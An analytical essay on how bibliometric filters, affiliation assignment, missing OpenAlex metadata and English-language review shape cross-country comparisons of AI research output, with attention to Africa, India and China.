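Stanford HAI takes the 100 most cited AI publications of each year in OpenAlex and credits every country that appears on them. For 2024 the United States has 46, China 41, Hong Kong 15 and Australia 14. India has 4, the fewest of the ten places in the chart, although it is slightly ahead of the United States in the full count. India and China are the only LMICs among the ten. With only 100 papers, small changes look large. Australia's count rose from 2 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, but its AI research is unlikely to have become seven times better in a year. The Stanford team also warns that the set can change as citations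 accumulate.

### How much the filters remove

Of the 257,890 AI publications that Stanford HAI counts for 2024, journals have about 124,000, or 48%, and conferences about 62,000, or 24%. The text beside the chart gives journals 62.8%, which the chart does not support. If journals had 62.8% and conferences the 23.8% that the text gives them, 13.4% would remain for everything else, but preprint servers alone account for 24%. The figures here follow the chart. (Its categories add up to about 264,000, a little more than the total, so the shares are approximate.)

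A rule that keeps only conference papers drops about three quarters of the literature, regardless of quality. It also wrongly drops some conference papers, because authors often post a preprint first and the database may not yet have recorded the conference.

The lists of top venues are far narrower. In *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race*, Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues (2026) counted 8,905 papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2024.

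| Filter | Papers left in 2024 | Share of all AI publications |
|---|---|---|
| None | 257,890 | 100% |
| Conference papers | 62,030 | 24% |
| NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | 8,905 | 3.5% |
| The 100 most cited | 100 | 0.04% |

Even a longer list of top conferences covers only a small share of AI papers. *Publication Trends in Artificial Intelligence Conferences* (Azad and Banu, 2024) counted 87,137 papers at 11 leading conferences from 2014 to 2023. Stanford HAI's annual total rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to about 243,000 in 2023, so the total for the decade was between 1.0 and 2.4 million. The 11 conferences published between 4% and 9% of those papers.

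These papers are also concentrated among a small group of researchers. Azad and Banu found that 1% of authors at the 2023 meeting of CVPR, the main computer vision conference, contributed to more than half of the papers. One researcher had over 80 papers at the 11 conferences that year. The exception is IJCAI, which limits each author to eight submissions. Authors with five or more papers there contribute to less than 3% of the total. This concentration hardly affects a count for the United States, but in a small country the arrival or departure of one productive laboratory can look like a national trend.

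### Shares by income group

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues give each paper a weight of one, split equally among its institutions, and match each institution to its country's World Bank income group for that year. Their "LMIC" column covers only lower-middle-income countries, so anyone who reads it as all low- and middle-income countries will wrongly assume that it includes China, Brazil and South Africa.

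The table below pools their counts for the three conferences. It excludes papers whose institutions they could not place, and it omits 2022 and 2023 because ICLR's numbers for those years are implausibly high (3,804 papers in 2023, compared with 2,260 in 2024) and may include rejected submissions.

| Conferences | High income | Upper-middle | Lower-middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, 2018 | 92.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% | 0.04% |
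| All three, 2021 | 88.7% | 10.1% | 1.2% | 0.02% |
| All three, 2024 | 77.2% | 22.1% | 0.7% | 0.02% |
| All three, 2025 | 72.7% | 26.2% | 1.1% | 0.04% |
| ICLR only, 2026 | 68.3% | 30.7% | 1.0% | under 0.01% |

High-income countries' share of conference papers fell by almost 20 percentage points between 2018 and 2025, and upper-middle-income countries gained nearly all of that share. Most of the gain is surely China's, although Bakhtiarifard and colleagues publish no breakdown by country. Lower-middle-income countries went from the equivalent of 12 papers to 114, but their share stayed close to 1% because the conferences grew so fast. Low-income countries together had the equivalent of fewer than five papers in 2025.

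Bakhtiarifard and colleagues conclude that the distribution has become more skewed against LMICs in recent years. But in their own counts, the combined share of LMICs rose from under 8% to 27%. The conclusion may hold for LMICs other than China, but testing that would require a breakdown by country.

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues (2025) could not assign 11% of the papers at the three conferences to a country, and at NeurIPS alone it was 20%. These missing papers could affect the comparison. If lower-middle-income countries were ten times as common among the unassigned papers as among the rest, which seems a generous assumption, those countries' share would be about 2% instead of 1%.

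Changes in countries' income class also affect these counts. Between NeurIPS 2009 and 2010, the lower-middle-income group fell from 10.8 papers to 3.8 and the upper-middle-income group rose from 0.4 to 9.4, most likely because China moved from the lower group to the upper one.

Counting only top conferences sharply reduces the shares of some countries, such as India. In 2024, India had 12.4% of the AI publications with a known country (7.55% of all AI publications), but all lower-middle-income countries together, including India, had only 0.7% at the three conferences. India's share was therefore at least 17 times smaller at the conferences. The two sources divide credit for joint papers differently, but that cannot explain a gap this large, because dividing the credit would only halve India's count even if every Indian paper had one foreign partner institution.

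Counting only papers at the three conferences lowers China's share far less than India's. China had about 29% of the publications with a known country in 2024. Upper-middle-income countries, which include China, had 22% of the papers at the three conferences that year and 26% the next, so China's own share of those papers was smaller still.

The choice of conferences matters nearly as much as the decision to filter. In 2019, China had 31% of the papers at CSET's 13 conferences, while all upper-middle-income countries together, including China, had only 6.9% at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Different rules for counting joint papers probably account for part of the gap. Much of the rest must come from CSET's other conferences, where China presumably had a larger share.

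Older rankings need care for the same reason. *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development* (Chan, Okolo and colleagues, 2021) cites a ranking of countries by their papers at NeurIPS and ICML in 2020. No country in the top ten was in Latin America, Africa or Southeast Asia, and the highest-ranked country it names from those regions, Vietnam, came 27th. Policy papers that repeat this ranking today are using outdated data, because upper-middle-income countries' share of papers at those two conferences has tripled since 2020, from about 8%. The 2020 data may still be about right for lower-middle-income countries, whose share was 1.3% that year.

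### Computer vision in Africa

The most detailed study of one region is *The State of Computer Vision Research in Africa* (2024). Omotayo, Mbilinyi and colleagues searched Scopus for papers from 2012 to 2022 that contained "image" or "computer vision" and had at least one author at an African institution, and found about 63,000. For comparison, they collected about 45,000 papers from anywhere in the world published at seven leading conferences and in two leading journals. Africa had 0.06% of the authorships in this second set (an authorship is one researcher on one paper), and North America and Asia together had 74%.

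Assuming four authors per paper, the 45,000 papers have about 180,000 authorships, of which Africa has about 110 over the decade. Africa's share did not grow steadily over that period.

The larger number is too high because a search for "image" also finds astronomy papers, and "galaxies" was one of the most common keywords in the African set. A narrower search returned about 18,000 papers. About 12,000 remained after the researchers removed irrelevant ones, including some from Papua New Guinea that the database had placed in Africa. They checked a sample of the remaining papers by hand and found that 91% were about computer vision. That is still a substantial literature, and it leaves out whatever Africans publish in French or Arabic, or in journals that Scopus does not cover.

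Omotayo and colleagues give no world total for computer vision papers, so comparing Africa's share before and after the filter requires a second source. According to Stanford HAI, Sub-Saharan Africa alone had 0.83% of all AI publications in 2024, about 14 times the share that all of Africa had at the top venues. The comparison is rough, because African output grew over the decade, so an average for 2012 to 2022 would be lower than the 2024 figure. The counting methods also differ. Stanford HAI counts a paper for a region if one author works there, whereas the top-venue figure is a share of authorships, which falls with every foreign co-author. Even if each of these two problems had doubled the ratio, Africa's share at top venues would still be less than a third of its share overall. The 0.83% excludes North Africa, one of the continent's two most productive regions, so including it would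 widen the gap.

Research on language technology shows a similar pattern. Tint (2026), in *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'*, searched the field's main paper archive for 15 topics and recorded where the 50 highest-ranked authors on each topic worked. Two of the 750 were at African institutions. The rankings depend on the search engine, so this is a weaker measure than a count of papers, but it covers a different set of venues.

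### Why so few papers reach the top venues

Researchers in Africa mostly blame a lack of resources. Omotayo and colleagues received 115 responses to a questionnaire about barriers in computer vision, and the three barriers cited most often were funding, access to resources such as computing power, and the scarcity of African datasets. Almost three quarters of the respondents were students, and half came from East Africa, while institutions in North and South Africa publish 88.5% of the papers. The responses therefore reflect the difficulties of newcomers better than those of established authors. Still, other evidence clearly shows the equipment gap. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues mapped the 500 fastest publicly known supercomputers as of November 2025 and found Africa largely unrepresented.

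China's rise also supports this explanation. China is not in the high-income group and its researchers mostly write in a second language, but its share of papers at these conferences went from small to large in under ten years while it invested heavily. Newcomers with money can evidently publish at these venues. But Chinese universities also reward papers at these conferences, so investment may not explain all of the growth.

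Counts of top-conference papers don't show whether a country's other papers are worse or were never submitted to those conferences. A country with five papers at a conference may have submitted 200 or six. ICLR leaves many rejected submissions public, so an analyst could count submissions there by country and compare acceptance rates, though reviewers may not treat authors from all countries alike.

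Top venues may also prefer general methods to local applications. Omotayo and colleagues list ten published datasets that have at least one African author. The two that appeared at CVPR are not specifically African. One contains video from about 74 places around the world, and the other contains pictures of waste from the United States. The datasets on avocado trees in drone images, land cover in a region of Madagascar and lightning over Johannesburg all appeared in *Data in Brief*, a journal with little prestige. One exception is a dataset for detecting malaria and sickle cells in blood, which appeared at a leading conference on medical imaging. These ten datasets illustrate the pattern, but they can't measure it because they are not a random sample.

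Other evidence suggests that subject matter is only part of the explanation. Image segmentation, the division of a picture into meaningful parts, is a standard problem at top venues and among the most common topics in African papers. Northern Africa produces about 90% of those papers, yet Africa as a whole is almost absent from the top venues. Some of these papers may apply known methods to medical scans, in which case a preference for general methods could still help explain their absence. But CSET found that surveillance and industrial applications were well represented among China's highly cited and top-venue papers, which shows that applied work can meet these criteria.

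African researchers meet at the Deep Learning Indaba and Data Science Africa, and Latin American researchers meet at Khipu. These regional meetings offer teaching, and participants also present their own work. If a meeting publishes no formal proceedings, Scopus and OpenAlex have no record of its talks and posters.

This is a real loss of information, but it can't explain the drop between all indexed papers and top venues, because both counts miss work without a publication record. It would contribute to the drop only if researchers took work to these meetings that they would otherwise have sent to NeurIPS. The opposite seems at least as likely, since Chan and colleagues report that members of these communities also publish at the leading conferences. An analyst could estimate how much regional work goes uncounted by checking how many projects on one Indaba's poster list appear in OpenAlex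 within two years, under the same or a similar title.

Workshops take place alongside the main conference, accept shorter or less finished papers, and often don't count as part of it. A paper on a system for diagnosing malaria from blood smears, subtitled "A case for a developing country", appeared at a CVPR workshop in 2020. A count of top-conference papers would include it only if the analyst counted workshops.

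Resources and incentives probably explain more of the drop than the other factors do, though no study has separated their effects. It is premature to call the drop a quality gap until someone has compared submissions.

### Do papers from some countries attract fewer citations?

Filtering by citations works only if equally good papers attract equal attention. Stanford HAI's figures for 2024 give some reason to doubt that they do. China had 17.8% of AI publications and 20.6% of citations, Europe had 11.1% and 19.5%, and the United States had 7.3% and 12.6%. The average American or European paper was therefore cited about 1.5 times as often as the average Chinese paper.

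This isn't evidence of unfairness, because American researchers may work on more popular problems or write better papers. If the figures include citations to work from earlier years, countries with a longer record also have an advantage. A fairer test would compare papers on the same problem, from the same year and conference. NeurIPS papers would suit this test well, since they have all passed the same review.

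Researchers often cite their compatriots, which gives authors in large countries a larger domestic audience than authors in small countries have, whatever the quality of their papers. CSET found that only 35% of the citations to highly cited Chinese papers came from outside China. Some of this is natural, because researchers in the same country read each other's work and study related problems.

The effect is strongest among the most cited papers. A new paper can cite an older one only once, so a paper from a country that publishes 45 AI papers a year, the average for Sub-Saharan Africa, can get at most 45 domestic citations a year. China published about 46,000 AI papers in 2024, so a popular Chinese paper can get thousands of citations at home. A Ghanaian paper would need nearly all of its citations to come from abroad to enter the 100 most cited.

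Analysts can reduce this advantage by excluding citations from the authors' own country, although that penalises large countries whose domestic readers have good reasons to cite. A milder option is to count the most cited 5% or 10% of papers instead of the top 100. This threshold is much lower, so a small country has enough papers near it for a meaningful result.

### Which questions the filters can answer

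A count of papers at top venues is reasonable evidence of who shapes published research in AI. Many researchers read papers from these conferences, and the methods that spread through the field often appear there first. A ministry that wants to know which countries to watch for new methods will learn more from a count of NeurIPS papers than from a count of 258,000 papers.

Even for that purpose, the filters increasingly miss work done by companies. In Stanford HAI's data, companies released 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, and universities released one. Yet companies' contribution to the 100 most cited papers fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024. A company that stops publishing drops out of both filters even while it continues to build the most advanced systems. Anyone interested in the most advanced technology, rather than the leading papers, also needs a count of models.

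The filters are a bad guide to where people with research skills live. African institutions produced at least 12,000 computer vision papers in a decade, many of them with foreign partners. Most of those papers may be modest, but writing one still takes someone who can prepare data, train a model and report the result. By the authorship estimate above, Africa had about 110 authorships on top papers in the field over the same years. A foundation that relied on this number would wrongly conclude that the continent has almost nobody to hire or fund.

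To measure a country's AI research skills, counting people is better than counting papers. The analyst can list everyone in the country who has published on AI in any indexed venue in the past three years, and count each person once. An author with 80 papers then counts the same as an author with one. The quality of the venue also matters less, since even a weak paper is some evidence that its author has done research.

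Many comparisons try to answer both questions with one number. Showing each country's share at several levels is safer, for example among all AI papers, at a broad list of conferences and at the three main ones. Analysts should fix the lists before looking at the results and keep the same conferences for every year. A chart of NeurIPS papers alone would suggest that India does hardly any AI research, but a table with several levels shows its share falling from 12.4% to under 1% between them, so readers can ask what caused the drop.

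## Assigning papers to countries

Analysts comparing countries' AI research have to decide which country gets credit for each paper. Nearly all of them use affiliation, the institution that an author names on the paper. This works well when a paper's authors are all in one country and its record is complete, but many papers have authors in several countries, and many records list no institution.

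### Full, fractional and first-author counting

Full counting gives each country on a paper one credit, however many of the authors work there. Fractional counting divides one credit per paper, usually equally among the authors. First-author counting gives the credit to the country of the first-named author.

An invented world with only three papers shows how much the choice matters.

| Paper | Authors | Full | Fractional | First author |
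|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in Kenya, 4 in the US (US first) | Kenya 1, US 1 | Kenya 0.2, US 0.8 | US 1 |
| B | 1 in Kenya, 9 in Germany (German first) | Kenya 1, Germany 1 | Kenya 0.1, Germany 0.9 | Germany 1 |
| C | 2 in Kenya | Kenya 1 | Kenya 1 | Kenya 1 |
| Kenya's credits | | 3 of 5 | 1.3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Kenya's share | | 60% | 43% | 33% |

Full counting gives a country the same credit for every paper it contributed to. Kenya gets as much for paper B, where it supplied one of its ten authors, as for paper C, which researchers in Kenya wrote alone. Fractional counting rewards a country's share of the work, to the extent that the number of authors reflects it, so small domestic teams do well. First-author counting rewards leading a project. In AI the first author has usually done most of the work, but the head of the laboratory tends to be listed last, and some theoretical papers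 list authors alphabetically.

The label "fractional" can mislead because analysts divide credit among different units. If they split each paper equally among countries instead of authors, Kenya gets half of A, half of B and all of C. That is 2 of 3 credits, or 67%, which is more than its share under full counting. Splitting by country instead of by author makes the most difference for countries that typically supply one or two members of a big foreign team. The counts of conference papers by income group in the previous section divide credit among institutions.

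Full counting gives each country on a paper one credit, so country counts can't be added up to get a regional count. A paper by one author in Kenya and one in Uganda earns each country a credit, but it earns Sub-Saharan Africa only one when papers are counted by region. The AI Index uses full counting, and its published shares add up to 100%, so they must be shares of all credits, not of all papers. If the world had only three papers, all with an author in Kenya and two also with an author in Uganda, Kenya would be on every paper but have three of the five credits, a share of 60%.

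### Papers with no known country

In Stanford HAI's count for 2024, 39.25% of the credits have no known country, more than twice China's share. In the regional chart, the unknown share is 37.33%, possibly because grouping countries into regions changes the number of credits a joint paper produces.

To find a paper's country, OpenAlex takes the affiliation text, for example "School of Computing, Makerere University, Kampala", from the publisher's records or from the article's web page or PDF. Software then tries to match the text to an institution in the Research Organization Registry (ROR), a public list of research organisations. The country comes from the institution's entry.

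Any of these steps can fail. The publisher may not have supplied the text, or the software may not recognise the university. OpenAlex advises institutions with missing papers to check whether their ROR entry lacks an alternative name or an important department. Even a recognised university may lack a country code. In *openalexR*, a thread on the OpenAlex user forum, Bredahl (2025) described a search by country that returned only 206 institutions and missed most of the universities it should have found. Another user traced the problem to missing country codes.

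CSET's corpus has a similar gap. ETO could not find a country for 28% of the distinct organisations in it. If most of these are small, the share of papers affected is much lower.

Some papers lack a country because their authors have published little before. OpenAlex sometimes infers an affiliation from an author's other recent publications, which it cannot do for a first paper. Stanford HAI lists a limited publication record among the causes of unknown affiliations. Countries with many new authors may therefore have more papers missing from their counts.

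The largest recent losses of affiliation data are related to publishers. Jahn (2025), in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, examined 13.5 million articles published from 2018 to 2025 in journals covered by a Swedish library consortium's contracts with 25 publishers. The September 2025 version of OpenAlex listed an institution for 95% of the articles from 2023 but only 61% of those from 2025. For the same articles, the new Walden version, released that November, listed one for 84% and 54%.

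Elsevier accounts for much of the fall. Only 6.3% of Elsevier's 2025 articles in Walden had an institution recorded. Elsevier and Springer Nature don't pass affiliations on to Crossref. Wiley does, and the number of its articles with an institution stayed stable. Technical faults in OpenAlex probably contributed too, because Elsevier articles from earlier years also lost their institutions. When Jahn looked up 500 of the affected Elsevier articles in mid-December, about a quarter had their affiliations back, so a count could change noticeably within weeks.

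Many older works also lack a country. *Frontlines and faultlines* (2026), a study of how the war in Ukraine has affected research, found no country for 64% of OpenAlex works from 2000 and 61% of those from 2005, all fields combined.

### Whether poorer countries lose more papers

An analyst could leave out the unknown group and recalculate the shares with little harm if papers from every country were equally likely to lose their affiliation. Evidence from other fields suggests that they aren't, at least for local journals, but there seems to be no study of this for AI papers.

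In *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex*, Alonso-Álvarez and van Eck (2024) studied papers published in African journals between 1996 and 2022. OpenAlex's records were much better for papers that were also in Scopus or Web of Science. Among 30 randomly chosen papers in neither database, 57% of the OpenAlex records lacked affiliation text and 80% lacked an institution. The sample is small, so the true rate of missing institutions could be anywhere from about 63% to 90%, but even 63% is far above the AI Index's 37% to 39%.

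OpenAlex often fails to identify institutions for articles in Chinese journals, even when it has the affiliation text. Of the 1.5 million such articles that Zhang and colleagues found in OpenAlex, 68% had affiliation text but only 44% had a linked institution, so about a third of the articles with the text were not linked to any institution.

Both results concern journals published in poorer countries, not authors who live there. If a Kenyan author and a German author publish in the same Elsevier journal, both depend on the metadata Elsevier supplies. *Widespread reference missingness disparities in open scholarly metadata* supports this distinction for another part of the record, the reference list. OpenAlex more often lacks reference lists for papers by authors in poorer countries, but journal prestige accounts for most of the difference.

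Databases fail to link some papers even to well-known institutions in rich countries. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) found papers in leading journals that Scopus linked to a German institution and OpenAlex did not, often because OpenAlex had no affiliation for the author. Results for less established journals and for organisations in developing countries could be very different, according to the study.

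A short calculation shows what is at stake for Sub-Saharan Africa, which had 0.83% of all credits in 2024. If a fraction *m* of the region's credits have lost their country, its real share is

0.83% / (1 − *m*)

The region's share is 1.3% assuming the average loss of 37.33%, and 4.2% assuming the 80% loss from the sample of African journals. The second figure is almost certainly too high, because it treats every African AI paper as if it had appeared in a journal that Scopus and Web of Science leave out. Still, uncertainty about one field in the database can change the region's share by a factor of three. Even the higher figure is only about half of North America's uncorrected share of 8.18%.

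The unknown group may also understate the problem for countries that publish mostly with foreign partners. Suppose the software recognises the American and German universities on papers A and B but not the Kenyan one. *Frontlines and faultlines* treats a paper's country as known if at least one author has a country, so neither paper would be in the unknown group. But Kenya's full count would fall from 3 to 1, and its share from 60% to 33%.

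Incomplete author lists have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues found that many records collected from CNKI's English site name only the first author. If that author works in China and two unlisted co-authors work in Pakistan, even fractional counting credits China with the whole paper.

An analyst could test for such losses by taking a few hundred papers with authors in the countries of interest and comparing the affiliations on the PDFs with those in the database. A sample drawn only from papers with no country in the database would miss joint papers for which the database lists one partner's country but not the other's.

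### Why China has 18%, 29% or 36%

Stanford HAI's figure for China is 17.76% of all credits in 2024. Excluding the unknown group leaves 60.75% of the credits, and China's share of those is 17.76 / 60.75, or 29.2%. The same correction raises the United States from 7.3% to 12.0%. Every known share grows by the same factor, so the order of countries and the ratios between them stay the same. But if one report includes the unknown group and another excludes it, China's share will be 17.8% in the first and 29.2% in the second, even though the underlying research is the same.

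Jason Hung's *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* gives a still higher figure, 35.91% for 2025. It uses OpenAlex data from the AI policy site of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The site's *OpenAlex Methodological note* explains how its staff prepare the data.

| | AI Index | Hung |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2024 | 2025, still incomplete |
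| Unknown countries | Kept in the total | Left out (about 51% of AI papers have affiliations) |
| Credit for joint papers | One for each country | Split equally among authors |
| What counts as AI | CSO Classifier, within computer science | OpenAlex tags for AI or machine learning |
| Language | English only | No restriction stated |
| Territory | Not stated, though other charts list Hong Kong separately | Mainland China only |
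| Preparation | Stanford HAI's own analysis of OpenAlex | Ready-made OECD series, downloaded in late 2025 |

The gap of 18.2 percentage points has three parts. Hung's figure for 2024, the year of the AI Index figure, is 33.12%, so the later year accounts for 2.8 points. Leaving out the unknown group accounts for 11.5 points, and all the other differences together account for the remaining 3.9.

Fractional counting may explain part of those 3.9 points, since it favours countries whose researchers write relatively few papers with foreign partners. The wider range of languages could also raise China's share. The published figures don't allow a separate estimate of either effect, but the counting method clearly matters much less here than the treatment of papers with no country.

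The unknown group also distorts trends. Stanford HAI reports that the United States' share of publications fell by 3 points in 2024, the same year the unknown share jumped. Some of that fall may come from American papers with no recorded affiliation. Techweez's reported fall in East Asia and the Pacific's share, from 35% in 2022 to 26.42% in 2024, is suspect for the same reason. China produces most of that region's papers, and in Hung's data China's share rose from 29.2% to 33.1% over those two years.

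In Hung's series, China's share falls from 28.66% in 2010 to 17.02% in 2015, then recovers. At least part of this dip is probably an artefact, because OpenAlex lost most of its CNKI papers at about that time. Using a statistical test, Hung finds a break in the trends of China, the European Union and India in 2012, and interprets the shared date as a possible sign of a worldwide transition. The loss of CNKI papers is a simpler explanation, since it would raise the shares of everyone else.

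### Where researchers work and where they come from

A Nigerian researcher at an American university counts for the United States, whichever method the analyst uses. In *Monitoring Diversity of AI Conferences*, Hupont, Gómez and colleagues (2022) report this problem in DivinAI, a European Commission project that measures the diversity of AI conferences. They used affiliations because conference proceedings give almost no information about where authors come from.

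Belay, Hussen and colleagues (2025) collected 1,902 papers from 2005 to 2025 on software that processes African languages for *The Rise of AfricaNLP*. They searched titles and abstracts for the names of 54 countries and 517 languages, had two language models sort the results, and checked the selection by hand. They could find affiliations for only 1,367 of the papers.

The University of Pretoria has the most papers, with 53, followed by Carnegie Mellon University in the United States with 44 and Saarland University in Germany with 38. Seven of the top 20 institutions are African, and they account for about 40% of the papers listed for those 20. One of the seven is Masakhane, a research community with members across the continent. The list also has duplicates, which show how hard affiliations are to clean. Bayero University in Nigeria appears under two names, with 12 and 8 papers, and would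 be among the top 20 if the entries were combined. The University of Hamburg and the University of British Columbia are split in the same way.

The counting methods give different results for the survey itself. Seven of its 14 authors are at African institutions, so Africa gets half the credit under fractional counting. Under full counting, three of the seven countries credited are African, excluding Masakhane. Under first-author counting, Africa gets no credit, because the first author's affiliations are in Mexico and the United States.

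Belay and colleagues chose papers by topic and did not record where the authors grew up or studied, so their survey can't measure how much African emigrants contribute. Some of the people behind Carnegie Mellon's 44 papers may be Africans who moved to Pittsburgh, and others may be Americans who work on Swahili. The survey does show that a large part of the research on African languages is not credited to African countries, and that outside money supports much of it. The US National Science Foundation and Google appear most often as funders in the papers' acknowledgements, ahead of South Africa's National Research Foundation.

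Migration data are sparse for the countries where they matter most. Stanford HAI publishes net flows of AI authors and inventors (arrivals minus departures) for 21 countries. The list excludes China and all of Africa, and India and Brazil are the only LMICs on it. In 2025 India had the largest net loss, 16.9, and Brazil lost 3.6, while the United States gained 26.0, down from a peak of 324.6 in 2022. These figures are 12-month averages, probably of monthly flows, judging by the chart's label. If so, India lost about 200 people over the year, from a pool of roughly 50,000.

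That is a small loss, but the count probably misses the most common route abroad. Zeki, the company behind the data, finds people through their research, datasets and models. A student who leaves Lagos for a doctorate in the United States before publishing anything would first appear as an author there, and would never count as having moved. The 2025 figures also exclude everyone who left in earlier years and stayed away.

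There is still a good case for counting by affiliation. A paper from a university in Nairobi is evidence that the university has supervisors, computers and paid time for research. A Kenyan ministry can't assign a Kenyan professor in Toronto, however able, to teach students in Kenya. Hupont and colleagues call assignment by affiliation biased against low- and middle-income countries, but they also argue that a low number of authors working in those countries points to unequal resources and gives funders a reason to send grants and scholarships there.

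Counting papers by affiliation can mislead people about how many researchers a country produces. A low figure for Nigeria may mean that many Nigerians who do advanced AI research work elsewhere, rather than that few Nigerians do it. Nigeria may also have paid for their schooling and first degrees, but their papers count entirely for the country that hired them. A foundation looking for mentors, visiting lecturers or people who might return needs to know about these researchers, and a count by affiliation leaves them out of Nigeria's total.

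For a comparison of countries' AI research, the argument for assigning papers to the country where the work took place is stronger. The database records that country correctly, so emigration doesn't create a coverage error. If researchers leave because there are no computers or salaries at home, the lower count reflects a real lack of research capacity. Adding emigrants' papers to Nigeria's total would hide that lack, and could lead the government to conclude that the country doesn't need laboratories.

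Emigrants' work belongs in a separate figure, which an analyst could estimate by following authors over time. ETO assigns affiliations paper by paper, so someone who moves from Georgetown to Oxford counts for the United States before the move and for Britain after it. With reliable author identifiers, an analyst could list everyone whose earliest papers came from Nigeria and see where they work now. This method misses people who left before their first paper, so the result is a minimum. Public CVs and profiles that list first degrees would identify more of them, but collecting these by hand is slow. Guessing origins from names is quicker but unreliable, particularly for names that are common in more than one country.

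When OpenAlex infers missing affiliations, it adds a small error in both directions. If a researcher publishes from Lagos for years and then moves to Toronto, OpenAlex may assign their first Canadian paper to Nigeria. After a researcher returns home, it may likewise keep assigning their papers to the country they left.

### Credit for a minor role abroad

Full counting can also make a country's research look stronger than it is. In the worked example, Kenya gets a whole credit for paper B because of one author out of ten. That author may have designed the study, or may have only helped a German team collect photographs of crops, without working on the model. If Kenya's full count rose from 3 to 30 because of such papers, a ministry might believe that the country had gained AI laboratories rather than foreign partners.

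It is unknown how often this happens in AI, but the ratio of a country's fractional count to its full count gives a first indication. For Kenya in the example it is 1.3 / 3, or 0.43, and for a country that publishes only on its own it is 1. A low ratio means that a country's authors tend to be a small part of large teams, but they may still have contributed a lot. Fractional counting assumes all authors contributed equally, so a Kenyan who had the main idea for a ten-author paper earns Kenya only a tenth of a credit.

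Author order is weak evidence of who led a project. If a country's researchers appear on many papers but are rarely the first or last author, they probably lead few of the projects they join. Some papers also include a statement of who did what, and a ministry would learn more about its researchers' roles from reading 50 of these than from any formula.

Countries can instead lose credit on papers with very long author lists. According to a user in *Affiliation loss in 100+ authors works*, a thread on the OpenAlex forum, OpenAlex does not index affiliations beyond the hundredth author. A country whose only author is listed 101st would therefore get no credit rather than a full one. Such papers are a small part of the AI literature, but a few of them could noticeably change the count for a country with 45 AI papers a year. Analysts can avoid the problem by counting these papers separately or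 by taking the affiliations directly from them.

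## Writing and being reviewed in English

A database counts a paper toward a country's output only after someone has written it and a venue has accepted it, which in AI usually means writing in English. All of the top 100 computer science publications in Scimago, a journal ranking, publish only in English, according to Lepp and Smith's *You Cannot Sound Like GPT* (2025). Authors who grew up with another language may take longer to write, and so finish fewer papers even if every reviewer is fair. Reviewers may also reject their papers because of their language or country.

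### How much extra work English takes

The best evidence on the extra work for non-native English speakers comes from other sciences. For *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science* (2023), Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues surveyed 908 environmental scientists of eight nationalities. They chose countries where income and English proficiency did not always go together, so that they could separate the effect of language from the effect of working in a poor country. Japan, for example, is rich but has low English proficiency, while Nigeria is a lower-middle-income country with English as an official language.

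The figures below are for researchers who had published just one paper in English.

| | Moderate English proficiency | Low English proficiency | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time to read a paper | 47% | 91% | Baseline |
| Extra time to write a paper | 51% | 30% | Baseline |
| Have had a paper rejected for its English | 38% | 36% | 14% |

The extra writing time disappears later in a career, but the extra reading time persists, especially for people from low-proficiency countries. Money also affects whether researchers get their English checked. Japanese researchers tend to pay for professional editing, whereas those from poorer countries with low proficiency mostly have nobody check their English, paid or unpaid.

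About 30% of early-career researchers from Japan and Spain often or always skip conferences held in English because of the language, and about half avoid giving talks. Both countries are rich, so travel costs are unlikely to be the main reason.

These are respondents' own estimates, and an author who blames a rejection on English may be wrong about the reason. The survey also included only people who had already published in English as first author. It missed anyone who gave up before that, so the true disadvantage may be larger.

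A rough calculation shows what the extra time could do to a country's count. If a native speaker spends a fraction *w* of the time for each paper on writing and *r* on reading, and these tasks take another researcher longer by *e*ᵥ and *e*ᵣ respectively, that researcher's output relative to the native speaker's is

1 / (1 + *w* × *e*ᵥ + *r* × *e*ᵣ)

With invented but plausible values of 20% for writing and 10% for reading, both groups in the table produce about 13% fewer papers. This is a serious handicap for a doctoral student, but it is far smaller than the roughly fourteenfold difference between Africa's share of all AI papers and its share at top venues. It also affects Japan more than Nigeria, so it does not separate rich countries from LMICs.

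### Whether reviewers penalise language

The Scholarly Kitchen's *From Language Barrier to AI Bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which abstracts in native-like English got higher ratings for scientific quality than abstracts of the same research in non-native-like English. Only the language differed, so it must have caused the gap in ratings. The effect may be smaller when reviewers read a whole paper, because they can also judge its proofs and results.

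Acceptance rates are much weaker evidence of bias. Suppose a conference accepts 60% of strong papers and 10% of weak ones. Even if reviewers are unbiased, a country whose submissions are 40% strong will have 30% of them accepted, and a country whose submissions are 10% strong will have 15% accepted. The second country would also get 15% if its papers were as good as the first country's but biased reviewers rejected half of those they would otherwise have accepted. Nobody can tell these cases apart without knowing the quality of the submissions.

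Lepp and Smith studied ICLR, which publishes its reviews. They collected 76,453 reviews of 20,827 submissions from 2018 to 2024, when reviewers did not see authors' names. Software counted the sentences in each review that criticised or praised the writing. The statistical model was

*Y* = *α* + *βX* + *γZ* + *u* + *ε*

Here *Y* is, for example, the amount of criticism of the writing in one review. *X* describes the manuscript, including the share of its authors in countries whose applicants to Stanford University must take an English test. *Z* describes the review, including its length and its comments on novelty or accuracy. The last two terms allow for other differences between manuscripts and between reviews. The coefficient *β* shows whether papers with a larger share of authors in those countries receive more criticism of their writing when reviewers make similar comments about the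 science.

Lepp and Smith found a significant bias against authors in countries where English is less widely spoken. The statistical result alone may not establish bias, because the study does not hold the writing constant and some of the papers may have been harder to follow. Their interviews with 14 conference participants on five continents make bias a more plausible explanation. Reviewers described linking certain features of the writing to people of certain language backgrounds, and those groups to the quality of the science, which hiding authors' names does not prevent.

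Reviewers can also legitimately judge clarity. Lepp and Smith examined 56 sets of reviewing criteria and found that 16% of the items concerned it. A conference could separate legitimate criticism from prejudice by offering professional editing to a random half of the authors who want it and comparing the two halves' scores. If editing closed the score gap, the writing was the problem, but any gap that remained between equally well-edited papers would have to come from differences in the research or from prejudice.

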